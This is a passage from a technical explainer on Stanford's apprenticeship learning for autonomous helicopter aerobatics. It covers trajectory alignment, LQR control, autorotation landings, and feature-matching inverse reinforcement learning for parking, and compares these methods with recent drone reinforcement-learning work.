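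Finally, $\tau^k_j$ is the step of the intended trajectory that matches sample $j$ of flight $k$. The intended trajectory has twice as many steps as the average recording, so the normal pace is two steps per sample. One step per sample means the pilot is flying that part of the manoeuvre at half the normal pace, and three means one and a half times. The pilot can therefore speed up or slow down without every later state counting as an error. The model fixes the first sample of each flight at step zero, so all the flights must begin at the same point in the manoeuvre.

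Coates and colleagues credit the basic form of this model to Listgarten and colleagues, who used it to align speech signals and biological data. Their version had no equations of motion and predicted that each hidden value would stay the same. The helicopter version adds the dynamics, the bias, the drift and the advice.

### Finding the path and the timing together

If the learner knew the timing, finding the intended trajectory would be a job for an extended Kalman smoother. If it knew the intended trajectory, it could work out the timing of each flight separately. It knows neither, so the algorithm alternates between them. Abbeel and colleagues list the steps in an appendix to their 2010 paper:

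1. Start with rough guesses. Typically, these spread each flight evenly over the intended trajectory, make steps of one, two and three equally probable, and set all the variances to one.
2. With the timing fixed, run the extended Kalman smoother over all the flights and the advice together. This gives an estimate of the intended trajectory and its remaining uncertainty.
3. Use both to re-estimate the variances.
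4. With the intended trajectory fixed at the smoother's estimate, find the best timing for each flight.
5. Count how often each flight advanced by one, two or three steps, and update those probabilities.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the results settle.

Step 4 uses *dynamic time warping*, a method from speech recognition. A recording of 1,000 samples has $3^{999}$ possible timings, a number with 477 digits, so trying them all is out of the question. But the best timing up to any sample must contain the best timing up to the sample before it. Let $Q(j,t)$ be the score of the best timing for samples 0 to $j$ that puts sample $j$ at step $t$. Then

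$$Q(j,t) = \log P(y_j \mid z_t) + \max_{i \in \{1,2,3\}} \big[\log \lambda_i + Q(j-1,\,t-i)\big],$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the probability of advancing by $i$ steps. The first term is high if the sample resembles the intended trajectory at step $t$. The second adds the best way of getting there. With 2,000 hidden steps, filling in the whole table takes at most about six million comparisons, and the group reduced this further by considering only timings within a fixed distance of the evenly spaced one.

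As an invented example, suppose the intended heights at steps 0 to 6 are 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25 and 26 metres, and a recording has four samples at 20, 21, 24 and 26 metres. Even spacing matches the samples to steps 0, 2, 4 and 6, where the intended heights are 20, 22, 24 and 26 metres, so the second sample is a metre too low. If the flight instead advances by one, three and two steps, all four samples fit exactly. The learner would then infer that the pilot climbed late and caught up, when he may just have been a metre low. We can't tell which is right from height alone. In the real problem, the same change of timing also has to fit the other state variables and the controls, so it is harder to mistake an error in the path for one in the timing.

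The limit of one to three steps also prevents a failure of plain dynamic time warping. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) uses dynamic time warping to score how well a learner follows a demonstration. In its example, a learner stuck at the second stage of a task scores as well as one that finishes, because any number of the learner's frames can match the same stage. In the helicopter model, every new sample must move forward along the intended trajectory, so a flight cannot stay at one stage. The model therefore has no good way to match a flight in which the pilot did pause.

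Step 4 is also an approximation. The algorithm should find the timing and variances that make the recordings most probable, taking into account every possible intended trajectory. The alignment step uses only the smoother's current best estimate of that trajectory, because the table method would not be efficient otherwise. Abbeel and colleagues say that they have "no guarantees" that this step optimises the original objective, although it worked very well in their experiments. So the usual guarantee for expectation-maximisation, that no round makes the recordings less probable, does not cover the whole procedure. The extended smoother's linearisation is a further approximation.

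Coates and colleagues estimate the variances while the intended trajectory is still uncertain, and choose the most probable trajectory only at the end. They explain that choosing both together, to make everything as probable as possible, would fail because the learner could pick a trajectory that obeys $f$ exactly and set the dynamics noise to zero. The peak of a Gaussian curve rises without limit as its variance shrinks, so this trajectory would get an infinite score even if it fitted the flights badly.

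### A worked example for one height

The smoother's calculation at a single step is the inverse-variance weighting used earlier for the car and the wall. All the numbers here are invented. At one stage of a manoeuvre, two aligned flights were at heights of 20 and 24 metres, and the variance of each recording is 4. The dynamics model, working from the previous step, predicts a height of 21 metres with a variance of 2. The inverse variances are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which add up to 1, so the estimate is

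$$0.25 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 24 + 0.5 \times 21 = 21.5 \text{ metres},$$

with a variance of 1. The plain average of the two flights would have been 22 metres. The dynamics pull the estimate down by half a metre because a height of 22 would fit less well with where the helicopter had just been.

Now suppose the pilot says the helicopter should be at 21 metres at this stage, and the engineer gives this advice a variance of 1. The advice and the existing estimate get equal weight, so the new estimate is 21.25 metres with a variance of 0.5. If the engineer had given the advice a variance of 9, the estimate would have moved only to 21.45 metres.

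The learner then re-estimates the variance of the recordings. The two flights differed from the estimate by 1.25 and 2.75 metres, so the mean squared error is about 4.56. The true height is still uncertain, so the learner adds the remaining variance of 0.5, which gives about 5.1. The flights were a little less reliable than the starting value of 4 implied, so they get less weight in the next round. The real algorithm pools errors over all steps and flights before it changes a variance.

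The published algorithm re-estimates the variance of the advice along with other variances, so the engineer's confidence in the advice sets only the starting value. If the flights consistently contradict the advice, the learner can increase this variance, which reduces the advice's influence.

### What alignment showed about the helicopter

Coates and colleagues plotted the baseline model's errors in vertical acceleration during the first 40 seconds of the airshow. Before alignment, the curves from the different flights suggested errors of roughly 1g to 2g but did not show exactly when they occurred. After alignment, the curves showed the size of each error and its place in the manoeuvre. In the lecture slides *Apprenticeship Learning for Autonomous Flight and Surgical Robotics*, Abbeel calls the consistency of the aligned errors the "key observation". The errors are consistent, he says,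 because the quantities missing from the model, such as the airflow and delays in the control motors, tend to be the same each time the helicopter flies the same trajectory. He compares this to muscle memory.

Alignment matters because averaging unaligned flights can easily smear brief errors. Suppose the baseline model is wrong by 2g for three tenths of a second, and two flights reach that point in the manoeuvre half a second apart. Averaging the errors at each clock time gives two separate errors of 1g. A model corrected with this average would still be wrong by 1g twice in each flight.

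Once the flights are aligned, the learner can go beyond the bias, which only adds a constant to each predicted acceleration. For every moment $t$ of the manoeuvre, it fits a new set of coefficients to equations of the same form as the baseline model's. It gives a data point from moment $t'$ the weight

$$W(t') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the *bandwidth* $\sigma$ is typically between one and two seconds. With a bandwidth of one second, data from half a second away count for 78 per cent as much as data from the moment itself, data from one second away for 37 per cent, and data from two seconds away for 2 per cent. The result is a sequence of *local models*. They can represent, for example, a collective control that has less effect halfway through a flip than at the start.

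A narrower bandwidth follows the changing airflow more closely but leaves less data for each fit. Even with enough samples, a short stretch of one manoeuvre may contain little variety. If the pilot holds the collective still throughout, the fit cannot separate its effect from a constant offset. The group therefore pulled the local coefficients towards those of the baseline model, so that the baseline determines what the local data cannot.

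Weighting the data by time alone let the group compute all the local models beforehand. If they had instead weighted it by how closely each recorded state and its recent history resembled the helicopter's present one, the controller would have needed a new fit for each of the roughly 52,000 predictions it makes per second in flight. The group fitted the local models after completing the alignment, because these richer models take longer to fit and have very little influence on the alignment. The bias already captures the average error at each moment, and the local models mainly add information about how the error changes with the state and the controls.

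A local model uses time in place of the missing airflow measurements. This works only while the helicopter stays close to the learned trajectory and has reached it by the usual route. If the helicopter enters a flip from a different manoeuvre, or a gust pushes it well off course, the airflow around it may differ from that in the demonstrations. The aligned errors are therefore evidence for the local models only on repeated flights of one manoeuvre.

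### How good is the inferred trajectory?

Coates and colleagues plotted the two loops in the pilot's airshow, and the inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than those in his demonstrations. They had given the learner no advice about roundness, so the improvement must have come from combining flights with different flaws under the same dynamics. This is encouraging, but the comparison rests on plotted paths, and the paper gives no measure of roundness. Nobody can measure what the pilot intended either, so a round loop is good evidence only because most people agree on what a loop should look like.

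For less familiar manoeuvres, the pilot has to judge whether the inferred trajectory matches the intended one. The group's software could replay the aligned demonstrations together, and videos published by Coates and colleagues show the inferred trajectory as a white helicopter flying among them. Test flights separately checked whether the real helicopter could fly the inferred path. The group had repeatedly failed to fly a tic-toc along a hand-written path, but the helicopter flew the inferred one at the first attempt.

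Much of the result still depends on decisions people made before the algorithm ran. The pilot flew about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre or airshow. Abbeel and colleagues report that typically about five were "reasonably high performance", and they gave only those to the learner. They do not describe a formal test for choosing them.

The model's structure suggests why they had to choose flights by hand. It uses the same recording variance for every flight, so it cannot account for one flight being much worse than the others, and its Gaussian noise makes large errors very improbable. In the worked example before the advice, a third flight that went wrong and reached 40 metres would raise the estimate from 21.5 to 25.2 metres. A model with a separate variance for each flight, or one that allowed occasional large errors, might have needed less manual selection.

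People also wrote the advice, decided that only position could drift, and set the bandwidth. The advice needs particular care because it can remove a fault that the pilot repeats in every flight, but also something he did on purpose. If he deliberately let a flip travel a little to keep the rotor out of its own disturbed air, the advice to stay in place would remove that movement as if it were an error.

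The group did not normally infer the trajectory again after the computer had flown it. Repeating the inference would have taken several minutes, whereas they could add the new flight data to the dynamics model and build a new controller in seconds. A tank of fuel lasted about eight minutes, so the faster procedure allowed several test flights per tank. Because the target trajectory stayed the same while the dynamics model improved, the two could become slightly inconsistent, and the controller had to compensate.

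### From one trajectory to a family of manoeuvres

The method learns one trajectory at a time, so learning a loop of one size does not give the controller a trajectory for a larger one. Abbeel and colleagues proposed building a library of short manoeuvres that a planner could combine into new flights, so that the pilot would not have to demonstrate every mission. The planner would need information about which manoeuvres can follow which, since one may end at a speed or angle from which the next cannot begin.

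*Parameterized maneuver learning for autonomous helicopter flight* (Tang and colleagues, 2010) presents an algorithm that learns a whole class of trajectories, called a *parameterised manoeuvre*, from several demonstrations. An engineer selects one trajectory from the class by setting a few numbers, such as the height of a climb. The Stanford methods treat differences between flights as errors, but some of the differences between these demonstrations are intentional and show how the manoeuvre changes with the chosen numbers. The autonomous helicopter flew several aerobatic manoeuvres learned this way.

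*Learning Parameterized Maneuvers from Multiple Demonstrations* (2009), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, also aimed to build longer trajectories by joining small parameterised manoeuvres. It used interpolation and probabilistic models to find these manoeuvres. Like averaging, interpolation can produce a result that violates the dynamics, so the result still has to be checked against them.

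Time alignment remains common in work on robot arms, usually as a separate first stage. *Learning from Demonstration via Spatiotemporal Tubes for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2026) aligns the demonstrations with dynamic time warping, then learns a tube around them that defines where the robot should be at each moment. It assumes that the demonstrations are within the robot's physical limits, which may be reasonable for an arm that a person has guided through the task. The helicopter method, by contrast, constructs a path that nobody has flown, so it has to use the dynamics while inferring the path to keep it flyable. *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes a similar two-stage method for hand movements, in which a mixture of Gaussian distributions merges the aligned recordings into one motion that is smoother than any single demonstration.

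Other researchers have questioned whether demonstrations should be indexed by time. *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization* (2026) resamples each recording so that neighbouring points differ by about the same amount of motion, measured from velocity and acceleration. This leaves fewer points in slow stretches and more where the motion changes rapidly.

*An Alignment-Based Approach to Learning Motions from Demonstrations* (2025) keeps aligning to the demonstrations while the robot moves. A robot arm learned a wiping task from six demonstrations, which covered a standard version and an inspection version. When someone pushed the arm during the standard version, the controller matched its new position to the inspection version and continued from there. A rival method that chose each movement from the arm's position alone wiped the object only once, because the path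 crossed itself and the same position required different movements at different stages. Repeated in-place flips pose the same difficulty, since the helicopter keeps returning to nearly the same position and orientation.

In aerobatics, many recent systems do without a pilot's recordings. In *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to fly a four-rotor drone by copying, in simulation, an optimal controller that had information the real drone would not have. The network then flew a real drone through loops and rolls, with accelerations of up to 3g, using only the drone's own sensors and computer. *Automatic Generation of Aerobatic Flight in Complex Environments via Diffusion Models* (2025) calls its training examples an "expert dataset", but an optimisation program produced them from rules for designing manoeuvres.

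*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning of Drone Aerobatics by Exploiting Geometric Symmetries* (2026) comes close to the parameterised library that the helicopter researchers wanted. Its controller learned basic manoeuvres by trial and error, and an operator can set their parameters, such as a rate of 5 radians per second for a flip. The researchers combined the manoeuvres by hand into longer sequences and flew them on a real drone. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains controllers for the F-16 fighter and the Hürjet trainer, still uses pilots' recordings. Its reward function uses both pilot-flown and artificial trajectories as references, and the researchers adjusted the function's weights for different manoeuvres.

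These systems avoid inferring a path from flawed flights, but with an optimiser, an engineer must still write down what counts as a good flip before the drone can learn one. The Stanford group could take most of that definition from the pilot's flying and add a few sentences of advice where his flights were consistently wrong.

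## Flying aerobatics and engine-off landings with the learned models

The Stanford controller compared the helicopter's estimated state with the target trajectory many times a second and used the dynamics model to compute corrections, because a helicopter cannot follow its target trajectory by replaying fixed control inputs.

### From a deviation to a control input

The core of the calculation is the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), the optimal feedback controller for linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Let $e_t$ be the deviation from the target state at step $t$, and $u_t$ the change to the planned control inputs. LQR assumes that

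$$e_{t+1} = A_t e_t + B_t u_t + \text{noise}$$

and minimises the expected sum of $e_t^\top Q_t e_t + u_t^\top R_t u_t$ over the flight. The matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ come from the dynamics model. The engineers choose $Q_t$ and $R_t$, which determine how much each kind of deviation and each control movement costs. The best correction turns out to be a matrix times the present deviation, $u_t = -K_t e_t$, and a program finds every $K_t$ by working backwards from the end of the flight.

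Suppose a vehicle is one metre off its path, the controller can shift it by any distance $u$ in each step, and the costs are $e^2$ for a deviation $e$ and $u^2$ for a shift $u$. If only one correction remains, removing half the deviation gives the lowest total cost, 0.25 for the shift and 0.25 for the remaining half metre. Removing all of it would give a total of 1. With two corrections remaining, the best first shift removes 60 per cent, because any remaining deviation adds to the cost over more steps. Far from the end, the share settles at about 62 per cent, or about 27 per cent if the cost of shifting is ten times as high. LQR also computes the *cost-to-go*, the expected cost from any given deviation to the end of the flight.

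A helicopter's dynamics are not linear, since its thrust changes direction as it tilts. Abbeel and colleagues therefore used an iterated version of LQR. It approximates the dynamics as linear around the target trajectory, solves the resulting LQR problem, simulates the flight, and repeats with a new linear approximation around that flight. The procedure can converge to a plan that is only locally optimal.

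It can also fail at the start if the helicopter cannot fly anything close to the target, as happened with the hand-written flips and rolls of 2006. Abbeel and colleagues solved the problem by starting with a fictitious model in which the next state was 99.9 per cent the target state and 0.1 per cent the real model's prediction. They then gradually reduced the target's share to zero. This step made little difference with the learned trajectories, because they were already nearly flyable.

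The group also had to change the cost function. Their early controllers switched the inputs rapidly between low and high values on the real helicopter, so the group added a penalty for changing an input from one step to the next. This worked for funnels, but flips and rolls need some fast stick movements. For these manoeuvres, in the 2006 design, the group first planned the whole sequence of inputs and then penalised only unplanned changes.

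Wind and model errors still caused persistent orientation errors. The group added a running total of past orientation errors to the state, so that the correction would grow if even a small error lasted. Without the total for heading, the funnel controllers were off by 20 to 40 degrees and often failed entirely, because the linear approximation no longer suited the helicopter's actual orientation. A similar total for position did not help and could make the controller unstable. Abbeel and colleagues suggested this was because a helicopter can push itself directly only along its rotor axis.

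### Replanning in flight

A gust can push the helicopter so far off its path that corrections computed before the flight no longer suit it. The later controller therefore used receding-horizon control. Twenty times a second, it reran the iterated LQR calculation from the helicopter's current state, planning two seconds ahead.

A two-second plan might bring the helicopter back to the right place at a speed that would ruin the next manoeuvre. To prevent this, the group computed the cost-to-go for the entire trajectory before the flight and used it to penalise any deviation remaining at the end of each short plan. In simulation, a five-second window would have been ideal, since the helicopter was usually back on its path by then. Two seconds brought it about 80 per cent of the way back, close enough for the precomputed cost-to-go to be a reasonable approximation.

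The computer had only a twentieth of a second to compute each plan. The 2010 paper gives the number of iterations as three in one place and four in another. If the calculation did not converge in time, the controller used the corrections computed before the flight and started again at the next step.

Abbeel and colleagues tested the window by repeatedly flying the second of their two airshows on a calm day, with winds below 5 miles per hour. The helicopter completed the airshow with a two-second window, a one-second window, and no replanning, but shorter windows led to significantly higher values of the cost function. Replanning mattered more in winds of around 20 miles per hour. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed the helicopter so far away that it had to turn 90 degrees inwards to get back. The group reported that the helicopter could not have done this with the precomputed corrections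 alone. The windy flights took place on particular days, so they show that replanning helped but not how often it would.

### Sensors, the ground computer and the safety pilot

The helicopter carried an inertial unit that measured acceleration, rotation and the Earth's magnetic field 333 times a second. Satellite positioning was accurate to about 2 centimetres, but only while the antenna pointed at the sky. For aerobatics, the group tracked the helicopter with two or more cameras on the ground, which gave its position five times a second to within about 25 centimetres at a distance of 40 metres.

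A radio link sent the inertial readings to a PC on the ground, where an extended Kalman filter combined them with position estimates from the cameras. In the group's simulations, noise in this state estimate and the delay from filtering out vibration harmed performance most, while random disturbances to the accelerations had little effect.

The PC sent its commands through a standard hobby transmitter, via a port normally used for training human pilots. The transmitter passed these commands on only while a safety pilot held down a switch. If he released it, the helicopter followed his stick movements instead, so he could take over at once. The paper does not report how often he did so.

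### Hand-written and learned targets

Stanford University's project page dates the videos of the first autonomous flips, rolls and funnels to November 2006. For these flights, Abbeel and colleagues learned the dynamics model from the pilot's recordings and wrote the target paths themselves. They also tried to use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the cost function's 24 weights from a recorded flight, but many of the algorithm's intermediate weights were unsafe to fly. So they adjusted the weights by hand wherever the computer's flying differed most from the pilot's. After about an hour of tuning, they had a controller that could flip indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter oscillated during flips, which it did not do under the pilot, so they increased the penalty for changing the inputs.

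The funnels were the most accurate of these flights. In a tail-in funnel with a radius of 5 metres and a speed of 5.3 metres per second, the helicopter had to lean back 30 degrees. Over twelve circuits, its root-mean-square error was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. According to Abbeel and colleagues, expert pilots can hold that accuracy for at most one or two circuits. The flips and rolls were also reliable, but the group later described them as novice-level.

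Learned targets and local models improved the rolls. The standard deviation of the helicopter's position in the plane perpendicular to the axis of rotation fell from about 4.6 metres to about 2.3, and the controller also used less collective. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the learned target, because the dynamics model had also changed. The control rate had doubled from 10 to 20 hertz, and the 2006 paper does not mention replanning in flight.

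The tic-toc, which the helicopter flew only with the learned target, gives clearer evidence. In this maneuver, pitch angle, horizontal motion, vertical motion and thrust are so closely linked that writing a flyable path by hand is extremely difficult. Abbeel and colleagues also found that many different cost functions worked well with learned targets, probably because a nearly flyable path requires fewer trade-offs.

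The first airshow included loops, stall turns, flips and a tic-toc, with no pause to recover. On its first autonomous attempt, the helicopter had a root-mean-square position error of 3.29 metres. The group added data from its own flights to the dynamics model and computed a new controller, which reduced the error to 1.75 metres. The autonomous flights were useful data because the computer flew so consistently that they stayed close to the target.

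Simulation could not have revealed the original error. The learner had built the target path and the local models from the same demonstrations, so the simulated helicopter followed the path almost perfectly.

Abbeel and colleagues concluded that their controllers flew as well as their expert pilot and often better. They based this on the pilot's agreement and on plots in which the autonomous flights typically followed the target more consistently than his demonstrations did. But the pilot had never tried to follow that exact target, which the learner computed from his flights afterwards. The plots are good evidence that the controllers' flying was more repeatable, but weaker evidence of its quality as aerobatics. The paper reports no scores from independent judges.

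### Landing without engine power

If a helicopter's engine fails, a skilled pilot can still land by *autorotation*. As the helicopter descends, air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning. A 5.5-kilogram helicopter sinking at 5 metres per second loses about 270 joules of potential energy every second, some of which goes into the rotor. Near the ground, the pilot pitches the nose up in a *flare*, which slows the helicopter, and then uses the energy stored in the rotor to cushion the landing. Pilots also use autorotation when the tail rotor fails, because disengaging the engine removes the torque that would otherwise spin the helicopter.

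Rotor speed is no longer constant in autorotation, so the group added it to the state and learned an equation for how it changes with airspeed and the controls. Large stick movements would have been dangerous during the recordings, since they slow the rotor and can make the helicopter impossible to control. The group therefore assumed that the strength of each control is proportional to rotor speed, which let them learn the effects of the controls partly from powered flights, where the pilot could move the sticks freely.

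The controller divided the landing into a glide, a flare and a touchdown. During the glide, it aimed for typical values from the pilot's descents: a rotor speed of 1,150 revolutions per minute, 8 metres per second forwards and 5 metres per second downwards. It began the flare 9 metres above the ground, as the pilot had. For the last half metre, it aimed to keep the helicopter level and motionless while the rotor slowed and the helicopter settled.

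For the flare, the engineers took the pilot's best demonstration and slowed it down so that it ended with no forward speed. The pilot, who could judge height better than the helicopter's sensors could, preferred to arrive fast and convert that speed into rotor speed with a precisely timed flare. The computer measured rotor speed more accurately than he could, so it could maintain rotor speed during the descent and needed less forward speed in reserve. An exact copy of his flare would therefore have been less safe for the computer.

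Each test began in an autonomous hover, followed by two seconds of forward flight. The group then reduced the throttle to idle, which disengaged the clutch and left the rotor turning freely, although the engine kept running. The helicopter landed gently and without damage in all 25 tests. The group described this as the first autonomous autorotation descent and landing. The tests had similar starting conditions, so they did not cover an engine failure at an arbitrary point in an aerobatic flight.

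A controller can also plan such a landing without demonstrations if its model is good enough. *Reachability as a Unifying Framework for Computing Helicopter Safe Operating Conditions* (2020) calculates the heights and speeds from which a safe autorotation is possible, along with a landing trajectory. In its computed example, a helicopter loses its engine at 500 feet and 75 knots and lands 9.06 seconds later. The example did not test the model against real airflow near the ground, which the Stanford group found difficult to model accurately. They instead used flight data to estimate a simple height correction.

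### Building chaos from flips

In *chaos*, the helicopter flips repeatedly in place while spinning rapidly about its vertical axis (a pirouette). The Stanford helicopter flew this maneuver without learning from a demonstration of it. The pilot demonstrated in-place flips, and the engineers changed the model so that the controller could add the pirouette.

The standard controller failed on the fast spin. It holds the controls fixed for a twentieth of a second at a time, and at the target rate of 320 degrees per second, the helicopter turns 16 degrees in that time. A cyclic input that tips the rotor in the right direction at the start of a step is therefore 16 degrees off by the end.

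Abbeel and colleagues dealt with this by separating the motion of the rotor disc from the direction of the nose. They removed the pirouette from both the target trajectory and the dynamics model, then used LQR as usual to find how the disc should tilt. They converted the result into cyclic inputs for the helicopter's current heading. To allow for the turn within each step, they rotated the desired tilting motion against the turn by half the expected angle, which is 8 degrees at the target rate. The tilt is then 8 degrees off in one direction at the start of the step and 8 degrees off in the other at the end, so the sideways errors roughly cancel.

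With this controller, the group could leave the flip unchanged and choose the pirouette rate separately. The learned flip made chaos possible, but the data did not teach the controller how to combine the two rotations. The engineers worked that out from geometry. The other flights also combined learned and hand-made parts:

| Flight | Drawn from the pilot's recordings | Supplied by the engineers |
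|---|---|---|
| Flips and rolls, 2006 | Dynamics model; a guide for tuning the cost weights | Target path and final cost weights |
| Tic-toc and airshows | Dynamics model, local corrections and target path | Form of the model, selection of demonstrations and cost weights |
| Engine-off landing | Dynamics model, glide speeds and shape of the flare | Division into phases, slower flare and touchdown target |
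| Chaos | Dynamics model and path of the flip | Separation of the pirouette, correction for turning and pirouette rate |

### Aerobatics without demonstrations

Much recent work on four-rotor drones replaces the pilot's recordings with trial and error in simulation. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to fly through a series of waypoints. A person chose each waypoint's position and tilt, and the network received a reward for matching them. Smaller terms in the reward discouraged abrupt commands and rewarded pointing the drone along its direction of travel, partly because human pilots fly that way. Training started the drone close to a waypoint, where success was easy, and moved the starting points further back as the network improved.

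In simulation, the network completed a course in 12.3 seconds on average, with an average tilt error of 10.2 degrees at the waypoints. A system that planned a trajectory and then tracked it averaged 16.9 seconds and 23.4 degrees. The network responded in 0.3 milliseconds, whereas the planner needed about 1.5 seconds, so only the network could react to moving waypoints. In real flights, a drone flew upside down through a gate moving at about 1 metre per second. These flights relied on a motion-capture system that tracked both the drone and the gate, and the paper gives no success rate.

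People can also judge flights instead of writing a reward formula. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), a drone learned a vertical figure of eight from human preferences, without a demonstration or a handwritten reward. The person needs to recognise good flying, but not perform it or describe it in numbers. This addresses the same difficulty as the Stanford demonstrations, though it may be less useful for a manoeuvre that only a specialist can judge.

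For aeroplanes, engineers can use their own knowledge to design the target trajectories. In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, both the artificial and the pilot-flown trajectories for the simulated jets specified only roll, flight-path angle, heading and speed over time. An engineer can describe the start of a loop as level wings and a steadily rising flight-path angle. The learned controller then produces the stick movements, so the engineer does not have to work out a complete and consistent set of states and inputs. The artificial targets tended to produce smoother manoeuvres than the pilot recordings did, but the flying looked less human.

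Recorded flights remain useful when the aim is to imitate a particular pilot. In *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control*, Sever, Demir and colleagues (2024) reproduced pilots' manoeuvres on a simulated F-16 at 56 combinations of speed and altitude. They trained a network on the results and transferred it to another simulated aircraft with one more demonstration. They then used reinforcement learning to adapt it to changes in the aircraft, such as greater weight.

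The drone results do not transfer directly to helicopters, partly because the two machines produce thrust differently. An aerobatic helicopter can reverse its thrust by changing the pitch of its blades, so it can hold its height upside down. The drone used by Han and colleagues could only vary its thrust from zero to about twice its weight. Upside down with no thrust, it accelerated towards the ground at 9.8 metres per second squared, so it would fall 1.2 metres in half a second if it started with no vertical speed. Any thrust would only add to this acceleration. The drone could pass through a gate upside down as part of a loop, but it could not hover there.

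Other drone designs avoid this limit. *TACO* (2025) reports continuous flips at a fixed point without loss of altitude, but describes them as more like loops with a tiny radius. *AcroRL* (2026) uses motors that can run backwards, and its real drone turned over in place with a root-mean-square position error below 0.33 metres. Training had to account for the delay while the motors reverse and for the different thrust they produce in each direction. *Variable-Pitch-Propeller Mechanism Design, and Development of Heliquad for Mid-flight Flipping and Fault-Tolerant-Control* (2024) describes a drone that changes the pitch of its blades, as a helicopter does, and that achieved sustained inverted flight in tests.

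Helicopters are also harder to simulate. Han and colleagues used simple equations of motion and prepared the network for their errors by varying the drag by up to 50 per cent and the response to commands by up to 20 per cent during training. At the drone's maximum thrust, 20 per cent is about 0.4g. The Stanford group's baseline model was wrong by up to 3g in vertical acceleration during some aerobatics, so the same amount of variation would not have covered its errors. Training a helicopter this way would require either a much better simulator or a policy that tolerates much larger errors. The Stanford group avoided both by using the pilot's flights to correct the model along the specific path the helicopter would fly.

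## Learning a driver's trade-offs in a parking lot

In a parking lot, the start, destination and obstacles change from one drive to the next, so the learner can't use an inferred path as a target, as it could with the helicopter. It has to recover the driver's trade-offs instead. The 2004 algorithm by Abbeel and Ng does this by comparing feature totals. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (2008), Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues applied it to recordings from Junior, Stanford's robotic car.

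### Matching totals instead of paths

Abbeel and Ng assume that the driver's reward in each state $s$ is a weighted sum of features,

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s).$$

The engineer chooses the features $\phi_1$ to $\phi_k$, such as whether the car is in the right lane, and scales them to lie between 0 and 1. The weights are unknown. Adding up the reward over a whole drive gives the same result as adding up each feature first and applying the weights afterwards. The expected total reward $U$ of a policy $\pi$ therefore depends only on its expected feature totals $\mu(\pi)$:

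$$U(\pi) = w\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later moments count for less.

A policy with exactly the driver's totals $\mu_E$ must get the driver's score, whatever the weights are. An approximate match is nearly as good. Abbeel and Ng scale the true weights $w^*$ so that their sizes add up to at most 1, which also keeps the length of the weight vector at or below 1. If the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ has totals within a distance $\epsilon$ of the driver's, then

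$$|U(\tilde\pi) - U(\pi_E)| = |w^*\cdot(\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E)| \le \lVert w^*\rVert\,\lVert\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\rVert \le \epsilon.$$

The bound works in both directions, so a policy that matches the totals is neither much worse nor much better than the driver.

A small $\epsilon$ may still matter a great deal to the driver. Suppose she gives collisions a weight of −0.999 and the right lane a weight of 0.001. A policy that matches her lane choices but is in collision 1 per cent of the time loses about 0.01 per moment on average. This loss is small relative to a maximum reward of 1, but it is ten times the most reward the policy can get from driving in the right lane.

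The bound also depends on the reward being linear in the listed features. If it is not, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest error of the best linear approximation. For example, a driver might always pass parked cars at a distance of two metres. If average distance is the only feature, a car that leaves four metres on half its drives and scrapes the parked cars on the other half matches her exactly. She would consider this much worse than her own driving, because the last few centimetres matter far more to her than the difference between three metres and four. The engineer would need to add a feature for very small gaps.

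### Guessing the weights and planning again

To find a matching policy, the algorithm alternates between choosing weights and computing the best policy for them. It starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature totals. It then finds the weights under which the driver outscores every policy so far by the widest margin. A planning program computes the best policy for those weights, and the algorithm adds this policy to its list. It stops when no weights give the driver a margin of more than $\epsilon$.

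Abbeel and Ng also describe a simpler version that can be worked by hand for two features. In this invented example, the totals are shares of driving time. The driver never collides and spends 60 per cent of her time in the right lane, so her totals are (0, 0.6). The starting policy's totals are (0.1, 0.2). The first guess at the weights is her totals minus the policy's, or (−0.1, 0.4).

With these weights, the reward for a moment in the right lane is larger than the penalty for a collision, so the best policy stays in the right lane and drives into slower cars. Its totals might be (0.08, 1.0). The algorithm then finds the mixture of its two policies whose totals are closest to the driver's. Roughly equal shares give (0.090, 0.602). Subtracting these from the driver's totals gives the next guess at the weights, (−0.090, −0.002). This guess is almost entirely a penalty for collisions, so the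 next policy will avoid them. The distance to the driver's totals has fallen from 0.41 to 0.09.

The second guess slightly penalises the right lane, although the driver spends most of her time there. Each guess only corrects what the earlier policies got wrong, so it doesn't have to match her real weights.

The algorithm returns a list of policies. An engineer can inspect them and choose one, or a program can pick one at random before each drive, with probabilities that make the average totals match the driver's. Random choice guarantees this match only on average over many drives, so some individual drives may be ones the driver would never have made, as the example of the parked cars shows.

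Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is limited and calculated how many recordings are enough. For 15 features, as in their highway experiment, their formula gives about 77,000 recordings as enough to come within 0.05 of the driver's average reward per moment with 95 per cent confidence. As with the helicopter theorem, this is far more than the method seems to need in practice.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where they knew the true reward. It approached the expert's score after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the methods that copied actions needed. The comparison favoured the algorithm somewhat, because it could use an exact model of what each move would do, while the simplest copying program moved at random whenever it reached an unfamiliar cell.

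Later theory offers the same kind of guarantee. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) seeks a policy that does well under every reward function in an assumed class, even when no available policy can copy the expert exactly. The guarantee still requires the true reward to belong to that class.

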